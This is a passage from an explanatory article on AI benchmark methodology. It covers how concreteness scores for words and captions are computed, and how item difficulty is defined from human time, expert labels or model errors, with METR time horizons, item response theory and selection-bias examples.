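Hessel and colleagues write that their scores predict performance before training, meaning the training of the retrieval system. Computing the scores requires an *image encoder*, a network that turns images into vectors, that has already been trained. They used ResNet50, which had been trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Its training used no results from any retrieval system, so the scores are fixed in advance in the sense used here, but they still depend on what an existing network can recognize.

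This matters because the same encoder supplied the image vectors for many of the retrieval systems in the study. Suppose ResNet50 can't distinguish two kinds of musical instrument from other wooden objects. The images for the instruments' names will then have mixed neighbours, so the names will get low concreteness scores. A retrieval system that relies on ResNet50 will also confuse the instruments. The low scores would predict this failure, but its cause would be the encoder's weakness, not the abstractness of the words. The team got similar retrieval results with a second network trained on a different set of images, which makes it less likely that ResNet50's weaknesses explain the whole effect. However, both networks were trained to label photographs, so they may share some weaknesses.

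Tater and colleagues show how much the encoder can matter. They collected images from Bing and Flickr for about 500 very concrete and 500 very abstract nouns. For each image, they found the 25 most similar images and calculated what percentage belonged to the same noun. They did this with several kinds of image vector, and the table shows three of them.

| Image vectors | Bing, concrete | Bing, abstract | Flickr, concrete | Flickr, abstract |
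|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 26.44% | 2.83% | 6.67% | 3.71% |
| SimCLR | 1.49% | 0.65% | 0.79% | 1.15% |
| Color only | 0.96% | 0.68% | 0.95% | 1.70% |

The Vision Transformer was trained to name the objects in ImageNet, while SimCLR was trained without labels to match altered copies of the same photograph. On the Bing images, concrete nouns were more consistent with both models, but the gap was far larger with the Vision Transformer. On the Flickr images, abstract nouns appeared more consistent when measured with SimCLR or color. The percentages in this reversal are small, and fewer abstract nouns had enough Flickr images (420, against 498 concrete ones). Still, an evaluator who used SimCLR on those images would have concluded that the abstract nouns were the more visually concrete group.

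The percentages are low but well above chance. Each of the about 25,000 Bing images has only 24 others for the same noun, so a random neighbour would match about 0.1% of the time. Even the abstract nouns' 2.83% is almost 30 times that.

One reason may be that many abstract words have a conventional picture. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, collected about 270,000 icons for 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but possible to imagine. They traced how two kinds of encoder, CLIP and DINO, recognize such words. The encoders responded first to colors and shapes, then to objects, and finally to the abstract idea, as when fire and an upset face led to "angry". An abstract word with a standard symbol could therefore score as visually concrete, at least in a collection of icons.

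The network processed icons that contained the written word through a different pathway. This could affect the concreteness scores of words like "intention". Tater and colleagues found that people often illustrate such words by writing them in the image. An encoder that recognizes written text would group these images together, making the word look concrete.

An encoder may also have had more training on concrete words. Ding and colleagues show that the captions used to train one version of CLIP consist mostly of concrete words.

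Kiela's team avoided some of these problems because their vectors came from hand-designed pattern counts, not a trained network. But the color scores in the table suggest that simple features may miss what makes two pictures of a dog alike. A better precaution is to use an encoder that isn't part of any tested model and check whether a second, differently trained encoder puts the items in the same groups.

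### Scoring a whole caption

Word scores can miss what a caption is about. "Wheat bread is always the healthy choice for lunchtime" contains several concrete words, but a photograph can't show that the bread is healthy. In *ICC*, Yanuka, Alper and colleagues developed Image Caption Concreteness, a score from 0 to 1 for entire captions that doesn't require the image. They assume that a concrete caption loses little information if software turns it into a picture and then turns the picture back into text.

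They test this in two ways. In the first test, an image generator draws the caption, a second model describes the drawing, and a program compares the meaning of the two texts. This can be too strict. "A small black french bulldog" scored only 0.6 after the second model described a dog with a white chest. In the second test, CLIP turns the caption into a vector, a language model tries to reconstruct the caption from it, and a program compares the two texts letter by letter. This can be too lenient, as the vague "A nice location" still scored 0.4.

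Yanuka and colleagues labelled 244 captions by hand to find the best weights for combining the two scores. They also adjusted for length, because short captions are easier to reconstruct. Computing each score takes seconds per caption, so the team used the results for 118,000 captions to train a small language model that predicts the combined score from the text, at 45 captions a second. "A sandwich sits on a small blue plate" gets 0.96, and "It does not look like something I would eat" gets 0.02.

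The final scores correlated at 0.75 with human ratings of 14,562 nouns and at 0.69 with the team's own ratings of 200 captions. The second figure is more relevant for benchmarks, but it comes from only 200 captions, rated by the people who designed the measure. The score is not very sensitive to grammar. When the team reduced a sentence about a computer, a tree, a boy, a table and a keyboard to a list of those five nouns, its score fell only from 1.0 to 0.89. Because the measure was built with CLIP and other pretrained models, it may have the same weaknesses as a tested model that contains one of them.

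A simpler approach is to add up human ratings. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) measures the "visualness" of a caption as the sum of its words' vision ratings in the Lancaster norms, ignoring words without a rating. Longer captions tend to score higher, even if their words are less visual. Twenty words rated 1.5 add up to 30, while five words rated 4 add up to only 20. An average would be safer for dividing benchmark items into groups.

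### Newer measures for words

Wu and Bruch compute concreteness from image captions alone, without the images. They reason that a word like "beach" occurs in a narrower range of contexts than a word like "thing". Their method turns a large collection of captions into vectors and finds the k captions closest to a word. The word's score is the share of these captions whose own nearest neighbour is also among the k, so it is 0.4 if four of ten captions meet this condition.

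This *Neighborhood Stability Measure* scored every rated word and reached a correlation of 0.58 with human concreteness ratings. Hessel's method reached 0.45, but on only about 1,000 words, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wu and Bruch used a fifth of the human ratings to choose k, so the new measure isn't completely independent of them. It works best on captions, and its correlation on questions, financial texts and web passages was between 0.31 and 0.39.

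They also tested two measures based on generated images, which Wu and Smith had proposed in 2023. A generator draws 16 pictures for a word, and software scores either how similar the pictures are to one another or how well they match the word. The first measure, which is close to image dispersion, had a correlation of 0.40 with concreteness, and the second had a correlation of 0.45. Generated images make it possible to score words that are missing from a dataset, but scoring all the words took about 120 hours on two graphics processors. A generator may also draw a word differently from how a benchmark's photographs depict it.

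Other recent projects have gone back to human ratings. *CREATE* (2026), a benchmark of creativity for vision-language models, filters candidate words by imageability. It estimates the imageability of unrated words with a language model trained on human ratings of 4,096 words.

Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026), in *Concrete Jungle*, use Brysbaert and colleagues' concreteness ratings to choose which word of a caption to change when they create misleading image–caption pairs for training. An image generator then redraws the picture to fit the new caption. The new pictures had a similarity of 0.62 to the originals when the changed words had an average rating of 4.77, and 0.67 when the average rating was 3.81. Replacing a more concrete word therefore changes the picture slightly more. Part of this difference may come from larger changes to the text, since the most concrete terms were often two-word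 phrases such as "fire hydrant".

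## Item difficulty fixed in advance and difficulty inferred from model errors

To report separate scores for easy and hard items, an evaluator first has to decide which items are hard. One approach uses properties that are fixed in advance without reference to AI models, like the concreteness ratings of words. Under this approach, an item counts as hard if people need a long time for it or often get it wrong, if solving it takes many steps, or if experts assign it to a high level. The other approach, *model-derived difficulty*, counts an item as hard if many models failed it.

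How "hard" is defined affects what a split score can show. If it means that people take longer to answer an item, then models doing worse on hard items is a real finding, because they could have done equally well on both kinds. When "hard" instead means that models fail the item, they do worse on hard items by definition.

### Measures that don't depend on models

Experts can sort items into difficulty levels, as exam boards do. The research group Epoch AI did this for FrontierMath, a set of 350 original mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 contain 300 problems that start at undergraduate level, and Tier 4 contains 50 research-level problems. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% on Tier 4. An average over all 350 problems, about 37%, would almost completely hide the weak Tier 4 result. These figures are a year old and don't describe current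 models.

A difficulty label doesn't guarantee that an item is hard. In *MS-Exam-Gen* (Basit, Hanif and Shafique, 2026), a language model wrote 3,058 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans in multiple sclerosis and labelled the difficulty of each as it wrote them. Twelve other models averaged 81.3% on the "easy" questions, 78.8% on the "medium" ones and 77.7% on the "hard" ones. Two of the twelve did slightly better on "hard" questions than on "easy" ones. The models averaged 79.3% on questions that drew on many sources, which the generator had labelled "very hard", slightly higher than their average on "medium" questions.

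In an earlier version of the harder questions, the correct answer was the longest option 68.1% of the time, so a model could often guess it by choosing the longest option. The team reduced this to 6.6%, but the difficulty labels still predicted little. A question's topic mattered more, since the models averaged only 67.9% on the lowest-scoring topic. No human expert reviewed the questions, and labels from experienced examiners may well be better.

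Evaluators can also determine some kinds of difficulty from the item itself. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, graded additions by how often a person has to carry a digit. Adding 341 and 526 requires no carrying, while adding 347 and 586 requires it twice. This measure is objective and takes little effort to compute, but it only works for tasks with a known procedure. Most questions can be answered in several ways, with different numbers of steps.

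Measuring an item's difficulty by human error rates requires volunteers but no theory of how people solve it. For GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, specialists and skilled non-specialists tried each question. Its "Diamond" subset contains 198 questions that the specialists generally got right and most of the non-specialists got wrong. This selection excludes some questions that are hard only because they are badly written, since specialists should get those wrong too.

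In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured the difficulty of a photograph by how long people had to see it to name the object, showing images for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Larger vision models had improved a good deal on images that people recognize at a glance but less on those that take longer, so an average over a dataset of mostly easy photographs would have exaggerated their progress.

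A single difficulty level can also cover items with quite different demands. A question about an obscure treaty, for example, might require a lot of knowledge and hardly any reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote rubrics for 18 demands, such as reasoning and specialist knowledge, and had a language model grade each item on all of them. They could then plot each model's success against the level of a single demand. As with concreteness ratings from models, it is safer if the grading model isn't one of those being tested.

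### Human solving time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, orders tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, most of which involve software. It then has an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps, attempt the tasks, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In symbols,

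P(success) = logistic(s × (log₂ H − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for the task and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. H is the agent's *50% time horizon*. If t equals H, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 8 hours and s is 0.6. Its predicted success rate is 86% on one-hour tasks, 23% on 32-hour tasks, and 80% on tasks of about 1.6 hours. Another agent with the same horizon but an s of 0.3 would succeed on only 71% of one-hour tasks, so it would fail about twice as many. A time horizon is therefore an aggregate too, and a reader who cares about reliability on short tasks needs the whole curve.

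METR's newest results appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months over 2019 to 2025.

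Human completion time is fixed in advance, but it isn't always measured. METR (2026) reported in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the other times. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the model. Results also became more sensitive to the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of older models fell less.

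*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how errors in the human completion times affect METR's results. METR had averaged the times of successful human attempts at each task and treated the result as exact. Including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Comparisons between models therefore seem fairly safe, even though the exact number of hours is unreliable.

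### Success by human time and by kind of task

OpenAI has begun to split results on its own research work by how long each task would take a person. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents complete an estimated 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the figure covers tasks researchers had delegated to agents. The figure is harder to interpret than a benchmark score because the researchers choose what to delegate. If they learn which tasks suit an agent, the success rate will rise even if the agent stays the same. If they start delegating more ambitious tasks, the success rate will understate how much the agents have improved.

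The results also varied a great deal by kind of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Some of this 54-point gap may be due to length, if checking a training run usually takes a person less time, but length alone probably doesn't explain so large a difference.

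The bands may be less precise than they look. With an error of a factor of 2.3, a task estimated at three hours might take anywhere from 1.3 to 6.9 hours, which is a wider range than a band of two to four hours. If OpenAI's estimates are about as uncertain as METR's, many tasks near the edges must be in the wrong band.

Even accurate human times might not be comparable across different kinds of work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time on METR's benchmark and inside two companies. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks instead of using direct measurements from METR. Still, a gap this large suggests that an hour of a well-defined benchmark task is much easier for a model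 than an hour of ordinary research.

METR's update includes some tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one that required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. A report that groups tasks by how long they take humans should therefore also describe the kind of work involved.

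### Difficulty estimated from right and wrong answers

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the items together. The simplest version has one parameter for each item:

P(correct) = logistic(ability − difficulty).

Item response theory uses the same curve as METR, but it estimates each item's difficulty from the models' answers, while METR uses the time humans take. Suppose a strong model has an ability of 2, a weak model has an ability of 0, and two items have difficulties of −1 and 1.

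| | Easy item (difficulty −1) | Hard item (difficulty 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model (ability 2) | logistic(3) = 95% | logistic(1) = 73% |
| Weak model (ability 0) | logistic(1) = 73% | logistic(−1) = 27% |

The strong model has the same chance on the hard item as the weak model has on the easy one, because the difference between ability and difficulty is 1 in both cases. Adding 10 points to every ability and difficulty would leave these differences unchanged, and therefore every probability too. A difficulty of 1 therefore has meaning only within the set of models and items that produced it.

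Researchers know only which models answered which items correctly. They record these results in a table with a row for each item and a column for each model, and a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 25 benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. For most of them, they chose 12 language models of very different sizes from across a public ranking and ran each one on every item up to 32 times.

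Sun and colleagues argue that a raw failure rate is not enough, because an item's difficulty should also depend on the capability of the models that fail it. In the basic one-parameter model, if all models attempt all items equally often, an item's difficulty estimate depends only on its total number of correct answers. The items therefore end up in the same order as they would by failure rate, and only the distances between them change. Adjusting for capability is much more useful when different models have taken different items. If strong models fail one item 40% of the time and weak models fail another 40% of the time, the first item is clearly harder, even though the failure rates are identical.

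The one-parameter model also assumes that each item is equally difficult for every model tested. The invented Models A and B from the opening section violate this assumption. A scored 90% on concrete items and 40% on abstract ones, while B scored 82% and 70%. Converted to the scale of the formula, abstract items are 2.6 units harder than concrete ones for A but only 0.7 units harder for B, so no single pair of difficulties fits both. Adding a second parameter for each item, as many researchers do, wouldn't help, because the more able model would still have the better chance on every item. A program that fitted either version to these results would treat B's advantage on abstract items as noise. Model-derived difficulty is therefore a poor way to discover that models have different weaknesses, unless it allows for more than one kind of ability.

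### Tests that adapt to the model

The second parameter is *discrimination*, which is how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The formula becomes

P(correct) = logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty)).

If the answer key is wrong for an item, strong models may do no better on it than weak ones, so the item usually has low discrimination.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use both parameters to choose different items for different models. They first estimated them from the published results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. The test of a new model then goes like this:

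1. The model answers a fixed first item.
2. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
3. It picks the unused item that would tell it most about a model of that ability.
4. It repeats the last two steps until it has used a set number of items.

The information from an item is discrimination² × P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This is largest when P is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, an item that the model has a 50% chance of getting right gives 0.25 units of information, about five times the 0.0475 units from an item that it has a 95% chance of getting right.

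The team tested adaptive item selection on snapshots of six models taken during training. To measure validity, they checked how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. The prediction was off by an average of 15.2 places with 50 randomly chosen items per benchmark, and by 8.8 with 50 adaptively chosen items. With 500 items, the gap narrowed to 9.1 against 8.3. Scores also varied less between successive snapshots when items were chosen adaptively. About three in four random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, contained a mislabelled item, compared with about one in a hundred adaptive sets.

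Adaptive tests rank models efficiently, but they are badly suited to reporting results separately for easy and hard items. Strong and weak models answer mostly different items, so there are few shared items on which to compare them. More seriously, a strong model gets hardly any easy items, so the test will rarely reveal its occasional failures at things almost every model can do, whereas a fixed set of easy items would.

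### The panel decides what counts as hard

Model-derived difficulty depends on the panel, the set of models used to estimate it. For example, Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items that no model in the panel solved get the same maximum difficulty. The estimates can't distinguish an item that the next new model might solve from one that might remain unsolved for years. They therefore recommend updating the panel regularly.

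The same thing happens with whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale, using a formula much like the one above. Its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because few models had done well on them yet. When almost every score is near zero, we can tell that a benchmark is hard, but we can't estimate its difficulty precisely.

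Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated an analysis with three panels of six models. They ordered each panel from weakest to strongest, had every model answer each item 20 times, and flagged items on which success didn't rise with model strength as it should. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 3.8% of items with a panel of Qwen2.5 models, 8.9% with Qwen3 models, and 28.1% with models from several developers. The cut-off flags up to 5% of sound items by chance, so the 3.8% is no cause for concern. With the mixed panel, more than a quarter of the problems had no clear order from easy to hard that held for all six models.

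The choice of panel mattered less on other benchmarks. With all three panels, weaker models beat stronger ones on 4% to 8% of items in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 48% to 58% of items in GPQA. Giving such items a single difficulty makes little sense.

Difficulty labels from a reasonably large and varied panel of models can be stable when the panel changes slightly. Basit and colleagues called an item difficult if at least 4 of their 12 models missed it, which applied to 781 of the 3,058 items. When they left out any one model, the label stayed the same for at least 96.2% of items. Sun and colleagues also found that leaving out single models made little difference. These checks don't show whether the labels would stay the same with a panel of models two generations newer.

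Items can also end up in the hard group because they are faulty. On 55 of the multiple sclerosis questions, five models from different developers all chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. The models may share a misconception on some of these questions, but on others the answer key is probably wrong.

### Choosing hard items by one model's mistakes

The most serious problem arises when the tested model's own errors define the hard group. Suppose two models, M and N, each have a 95% chance of correctly answering each of a benchmark's 800 easy items and a 20% chance for each of its 200 hard items. Both should score 80%.

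An evaluator who doesn't know which items are hard runs M once and labels every item it fails as hard. M should fail 160 of the 200 truly hard items and 40 of the 800 easy ones. The "hard" group therefore again has 200 items, but a fifth of them are easy items that M failed by chance. If M takes the test again, it should get 32 of the 160 and 38 of the 40 right, for a total of 70 out of 200. The same goes for N.

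| | M, first run | M, second run | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items labelled hard (200) | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| Items labelled easy (800) | 100% | 91% | 91% |
| All items | 80% | 80% | 80% |

M seems to have improved by 35 points on hard items even though it has not changed, and N seems to be 35 points better than M although the two are equal. None of these figures matches the true accuracy on hard items, which is 20%. The first effect, called regression to the mean, occurs only if M's answers vary from run to run. If M always gave the same answers, it would score 0% again, but N would still look better as long as the two didn't make exactly the same mistakes.

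Choosing the hard items with other models helps a lot. If ten further models had the same chances as M and N and made their errors independently, and an item counted as hard when at least five of them failed it, about 199 of the 200 hard items would be labelled hard, and almost no easy ones would. Real models are trained on much the same data, so their errors aren't independent and a real panel would do worse, but M's chance errors would no longer skew the choice of hard items against it.

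Several well-known test sets consist of items that particular models failed. ARC, a collection of 7,787 school science questions from 2018, has a "Challenge" part with the 2,590 questions that two simple programs both got wrong. One program searched for the answer in a body of text, and the other used statistics about which words occur together. Neither resembles a current language model, so choosing questions this way doesn't put today's models at a disadvantage, but "Challenge" now means only that a question was hard for two programs from 2018.

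*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is more of a problem for comparisons. Its organizers tested the submitted questions on several leading models and generally rejected those that the models could answer. This selection partly explains those models' low scores, and it may also explain part of the improvement in later models.

The size of the bias depends on how much models' errors overlap. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that the image classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. DenseNet-121, a classifier with a different design, got only about 2% of them right. Most of the photographs were therefore hard for that generation of classifiers, not just ones that ResNet-50 happened to get wrong.

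Keeping only hard items also makes a test less informative about weaker models. Hofmann and colleagues compared their method, which chooses items adaptively, with MAGI, a harder version of MMLU with 1,848 items. Ranks from MAGI were off by 14.5 places on average, compared with 8.3 for their method using the same number of items.

### Do people and models find the same things hard?

In 2024, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT models up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. On average, items that were easy for people were also easy for the models, but the models made errors at every level of difficulty, even the lowest. Larger and more heavily tuned models did better overall, yet they still failed some items that people find trivial, and they often gave plausible wrong answers where older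 models had avoided the question. All of these models are long out of date, so the error rates no longer apply.

The most direct recent test is *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which estimates how hard each of 228 METR tasks is for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

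If an evaluator split these tasks at 10 minutes, the 2-to-10-minute and 10-to-30-minute groups would probably get similar scores, but that would not show that the model copes well with longer tasks in general. Splitting at 30 minutes and again at several hours would reveal more. Some 20-minute tasks may take people that long only because there is a lot to read or type, which takes a model little effort. This is a guess, but it is consistent with the similar scores between 2 and 30 minutes.

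*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated models' capabilities without using human completion times. These estimates predicted the logarithm of the models' METR time horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, so models that are stronger on other benchmarks also tend to have longer horizons. The two measures rank models similarly, but they could still disagree about which items are hard.

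If skill at one difficulty level reliably carried over to another, one score might be enough. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy items and tested them on hard ones. These models often did about as well as models trained on hard items. The result held for several human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, and for one model-derived measure.

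Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They applied item response theory to the answers of thousands of language models to rank the items of six datasets by difficulty, then divided the items into finer groups. Training on either easy or hard items didn't consistently improve results across the whole range. The two teams measured difficulty differently and used different groups, so their results don't flatly contradict each other. But the newer study is a good reason not to infer the score on hard items from the score on easy ones.

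### Which difficulty to split by

Human-based difficulty is better when readers want to know what work a model can take over or how reliable it is at things people find simple. Suppose nearly all current models fail a puzzle that any child can solve. If items are split by human difficulty, these failures lower the score on easy items, which will surprise people, probably with good reason. Inferring difficulty from model errors would move the puzzle to the hard group, so the failures would no longer lower the score on easy items.

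Difficulty fixed in advance is also better for comparisons over time. A task that took an expert three hours in 2024 will usually still take an expert with the same tools about three hours, but nearly all models may now be able to do a task that most failed in 2024. If evaluators update the panel of models, as Hofmann and colleagues advise, items will move between difficulty groups, and a model's score on "hard" items can change even though its answers haven't. If they don't update it, the hardest items become impossible to tell apart by difficulty.

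Model-derived difficulty is more useful when the items themselves are not what is being studied. Developers can use it to follow a model's progress during training with few items, to separate two strong models, or to find questions with a faulty answer key. It is also available for any benchmark with enough published results, while timing experts on week-long tasks is so expensive that even METR mostly estimates how long those tasks take.

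Estimating difficulty from a frozen panel of older models is a reasonable compromise. The estimates don't use the results of the models under test, so they count as fixed in advance. They still reflect which items were hard for one generation of models, and a new model from the same family may have the same weaknesses. Hofmann and colleagues excluded the models they tested, and closely related models, from their panel. Evaluators who publish a model-derived split should do the same and list the models in the panel. If they must use the tested model's own answers, they should select the hard items with one set of runs and compute the scores from another.

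## What separate scores for concrete and abstract items have shown

Separate scores can show whether a system does worse on abstract items than on concrete ones. They can also show whether images help less with abstract items. These are different findings, because a system might do equally well on both kinds of item even if images help it more with the concrete ones.

Research from before 2025 is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested word vectors and retrieval systems that newer models have replaced. It is still worth knowing because the two main studies from 2026 leave many questions unanswered.

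### Word vectors with and without pictures, 2014 to 2022

Kiela and colleagues tested whether pictures improve a computer's representation of a word. They gave each word a vector of 50 numbers learned from a large collection of British texts and another 50 computed from its images. In a good representation, words that people associate with each other should have similar vectors, so the team compared the vectors' similarity with the word associations in the South Florida norms for 903 pairs of words. Both words were concrete in 304 pairs and abstract in 317.

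Adding images to text appears to have raised the correlation with human associations from 0.257 to 0.290 on the concrete pairs and lowered it from 0.189 to 0.167 on the abstract pairs. Both changes are small compared with the standard error of a correlation over 300 pairs, which is about 0.06, although the error is smaller when comparing two methods on the same pairs.

It is also unclear whether the team sorted the pairs by human ratings or by image dispersion. The counts of 304 and 317 are for pairs selected with human ratings, but the chart's caption refers to words classified as concrete or abstract by image dispersion. If the team used dispersion, the test is partly circular, because a word whose pictures look alike will tend to have a more informative picture vector.

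Using images only for pairs in which both words had low dispersion, rather than for every word, raised the correlation over all 903 pairs from 0.203 to 0.247. This gain was significant only at the 10% level, but a similar gain on another set of word pairs was significant at the usual 5% level.

Concreteness can also change the ranking of text-only models. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) had 500 people rate the similarity of 999 pairs of adjectives, nouns or verbs. "Coffee" and "cup" should score low because they are associated but not alike. They then compared three models trained on the same 150 million words. One was a neural network that learned to predict a word's neighbours, and the other two were simpler and based on counts of which words occur together.

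The neural network was the best model for adjectives, nouns and verbs alike, but it did worse than both simpler models on the most concrete quarter of the pairs. Splitting the scores only by part of speech would not have shown this. The result resembles the invented example of Models A and B in the opening section, except that here the overall winner is weaker on concrete items. Each quarter has only about 250 pairs, so a narrow lead could be due to chance.

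Later researchers used the same 999 pairs to test different ways of adding pictures. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) started with GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. They trained a system to predict a photograph's features from its caption, which taught it one adjustment that applies to every word vector. This adjusts even the vector for "justice", a word that hardly ever appears in captions. They compared the results with Picturebook, an older method that builds a word's vector directly from image search results. The table shows correlations with the human similarity ratings.

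| Word vectors | Most abstract quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most concrete quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (text only) | 0.433 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 |
| Picturebook | 0.144 | 0.275 | 0.462 | 0.607 |
| Picturebook and GloVe | 0.367 | 0.417 | 0.504 | 0.573 |
| GloVe adjusted with captions | 0.546 | 0.539 | 0.481 | 0.592 |

The text-only vectors did about equally well at every level of concreteness. Picturebook did very well on concrete words and badly on abstract ones. Combining it with GloVe improved results in the most concrete quarter and worsened them in the most abstract, much as Kiela's team had found. The adjusted vectors improved results in all four quarters, with a gain of 0.113 in the most abstract. Whether images worsen results on abstract words therefore depends on how a system uses them.

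Shahmohammadi and colleagues also reported that, contrary to the usual pattern, abstract words gained more than concrete ones when they pooled 8,936 word pairs from six datasets. They note that the very abstract pairs came mostly from SimVerb, a set of verb pairs, and the very concrete ones mostly from MEN, a set of words used as image labels. The adjustment raised the correlation from 0.283 to 0.385 on SimVerb but only from 0.805 to 0.851 on MEN, where the high score from text alone left much less room to improve.

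The larger gain for abstract words may therefore reflect the difference between the two datasets. Within the 999 pairs, the most concrete quarter gained the most (0.190) and the third quarter gained the least (0.058), so the gain did not rise or fall steadily with concreteness.

### Finding the image that belongs to a text

Hessel and colleagues provided the broadest evidence that concrete material is easier for multimodal systems. They tested 320 settings, which combined four datasets, two image encoders, five ways of representing text, four methods of matching texts to images, and two ways of preparing the data. All the settings draw on the same four datasets, though, so they are far from 320 independent confirmations.

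The systems searched in both directions, from text to image and from image to text. A test case counted as a success if the correct match ranked, on average, in the top 1% of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, that means the best 100, which is a fairly lenient standard. The *retrievability* of a word is the success rate over the test cases that contain it:

retrievability(c) = Σᵢ sᵢ꜀ × successᵢ / Σᵢ sᵢ꜀,

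where successᵢ is 1 or 0 for test case i, and sᵢ꜀ is how prominent the word or topic c is in that case. For a word, sᵢ꜀ is its count divided by the length of the text. If 100 captions of equal length each contain "dog" once and the system succeeds on 60 of them, the retrievability of "dog" is 0.6.

Hessel and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in retrievability their concreteness scores explained, using the three best-performing combinations of methods on each dataset.

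| Dataset | Variance explained by concreteness | Variance explained by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 64% | under 1% |
| Flickr | 33% | under 1% |
| COCO | 15% | under 1% |
| British Library books | 11% | under 1% |

Word frequency explained almost nothing in any dataset, so the differences in performance are probably not due to systems having seen some words more often. Concreteness explained much of the variation in Wikipedia but at most 15% in COCO and the British Library books. These percentages describe differences between words or topics, so they don't show how well concreteness predicts success on a single caption.

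Retrieval improved smoothly as concreteness increased in COCO, but in Wikipedia it became much easier above a certain level of concreteness. Splitting items into concrete and abstract groups would therefore represent the Wikipedia result fairly well if the cut-off were near that level. In COCO, any cut-off would hide differences within each group.

A more serious objection, raised earlier, is that many of the retrieval systems used the same image encoder as the concreteness scores, so both may reflect the encoder's weaknesses. One of the four matching methods also relied on nearest neighbours, as the concreteness score does.

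Another result from Hessel and colleagues bears on this objection. They compared the concreteness scores they had computed from Flickr and COCO with results from the 2015 ImageNet competition, in which research groups entered their own systems for naming and locating objects in photographs. The scores' correlations with the ten best entries' accuracy on each category ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 and were all statistically significant. The scores therefore also predicted the failures of systems that other people had built for a different task.

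This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. The encoder used to compute the concreteness scores had learned to recognize ImageNet's categories, so it may have had trouble with the same ones as the competing systems. Only 171 of the 1,000 categories had scores from Flickr, and only 288 had scores from COCO. ImageNet's categories are also nearly all visible things, such as animals and tools, so the result provides little evidence about words like "beauty". Human ratings would be a better test because they don't depend on an image encoder.

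### Text questions for models trained on images

In the first of the two main studies from 2026, Roy and colleagues tested whether training on images helps a model answer questions that contain no images. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 language models with the Llama 3.2 vision models built on them. All the models answered the same 12,260 text-only questions from seven datasets. The smaller vision model scored 77.5%, against 68.0% for its text-only counterpart, and the larger one scored 85.5%, against 78.8%.

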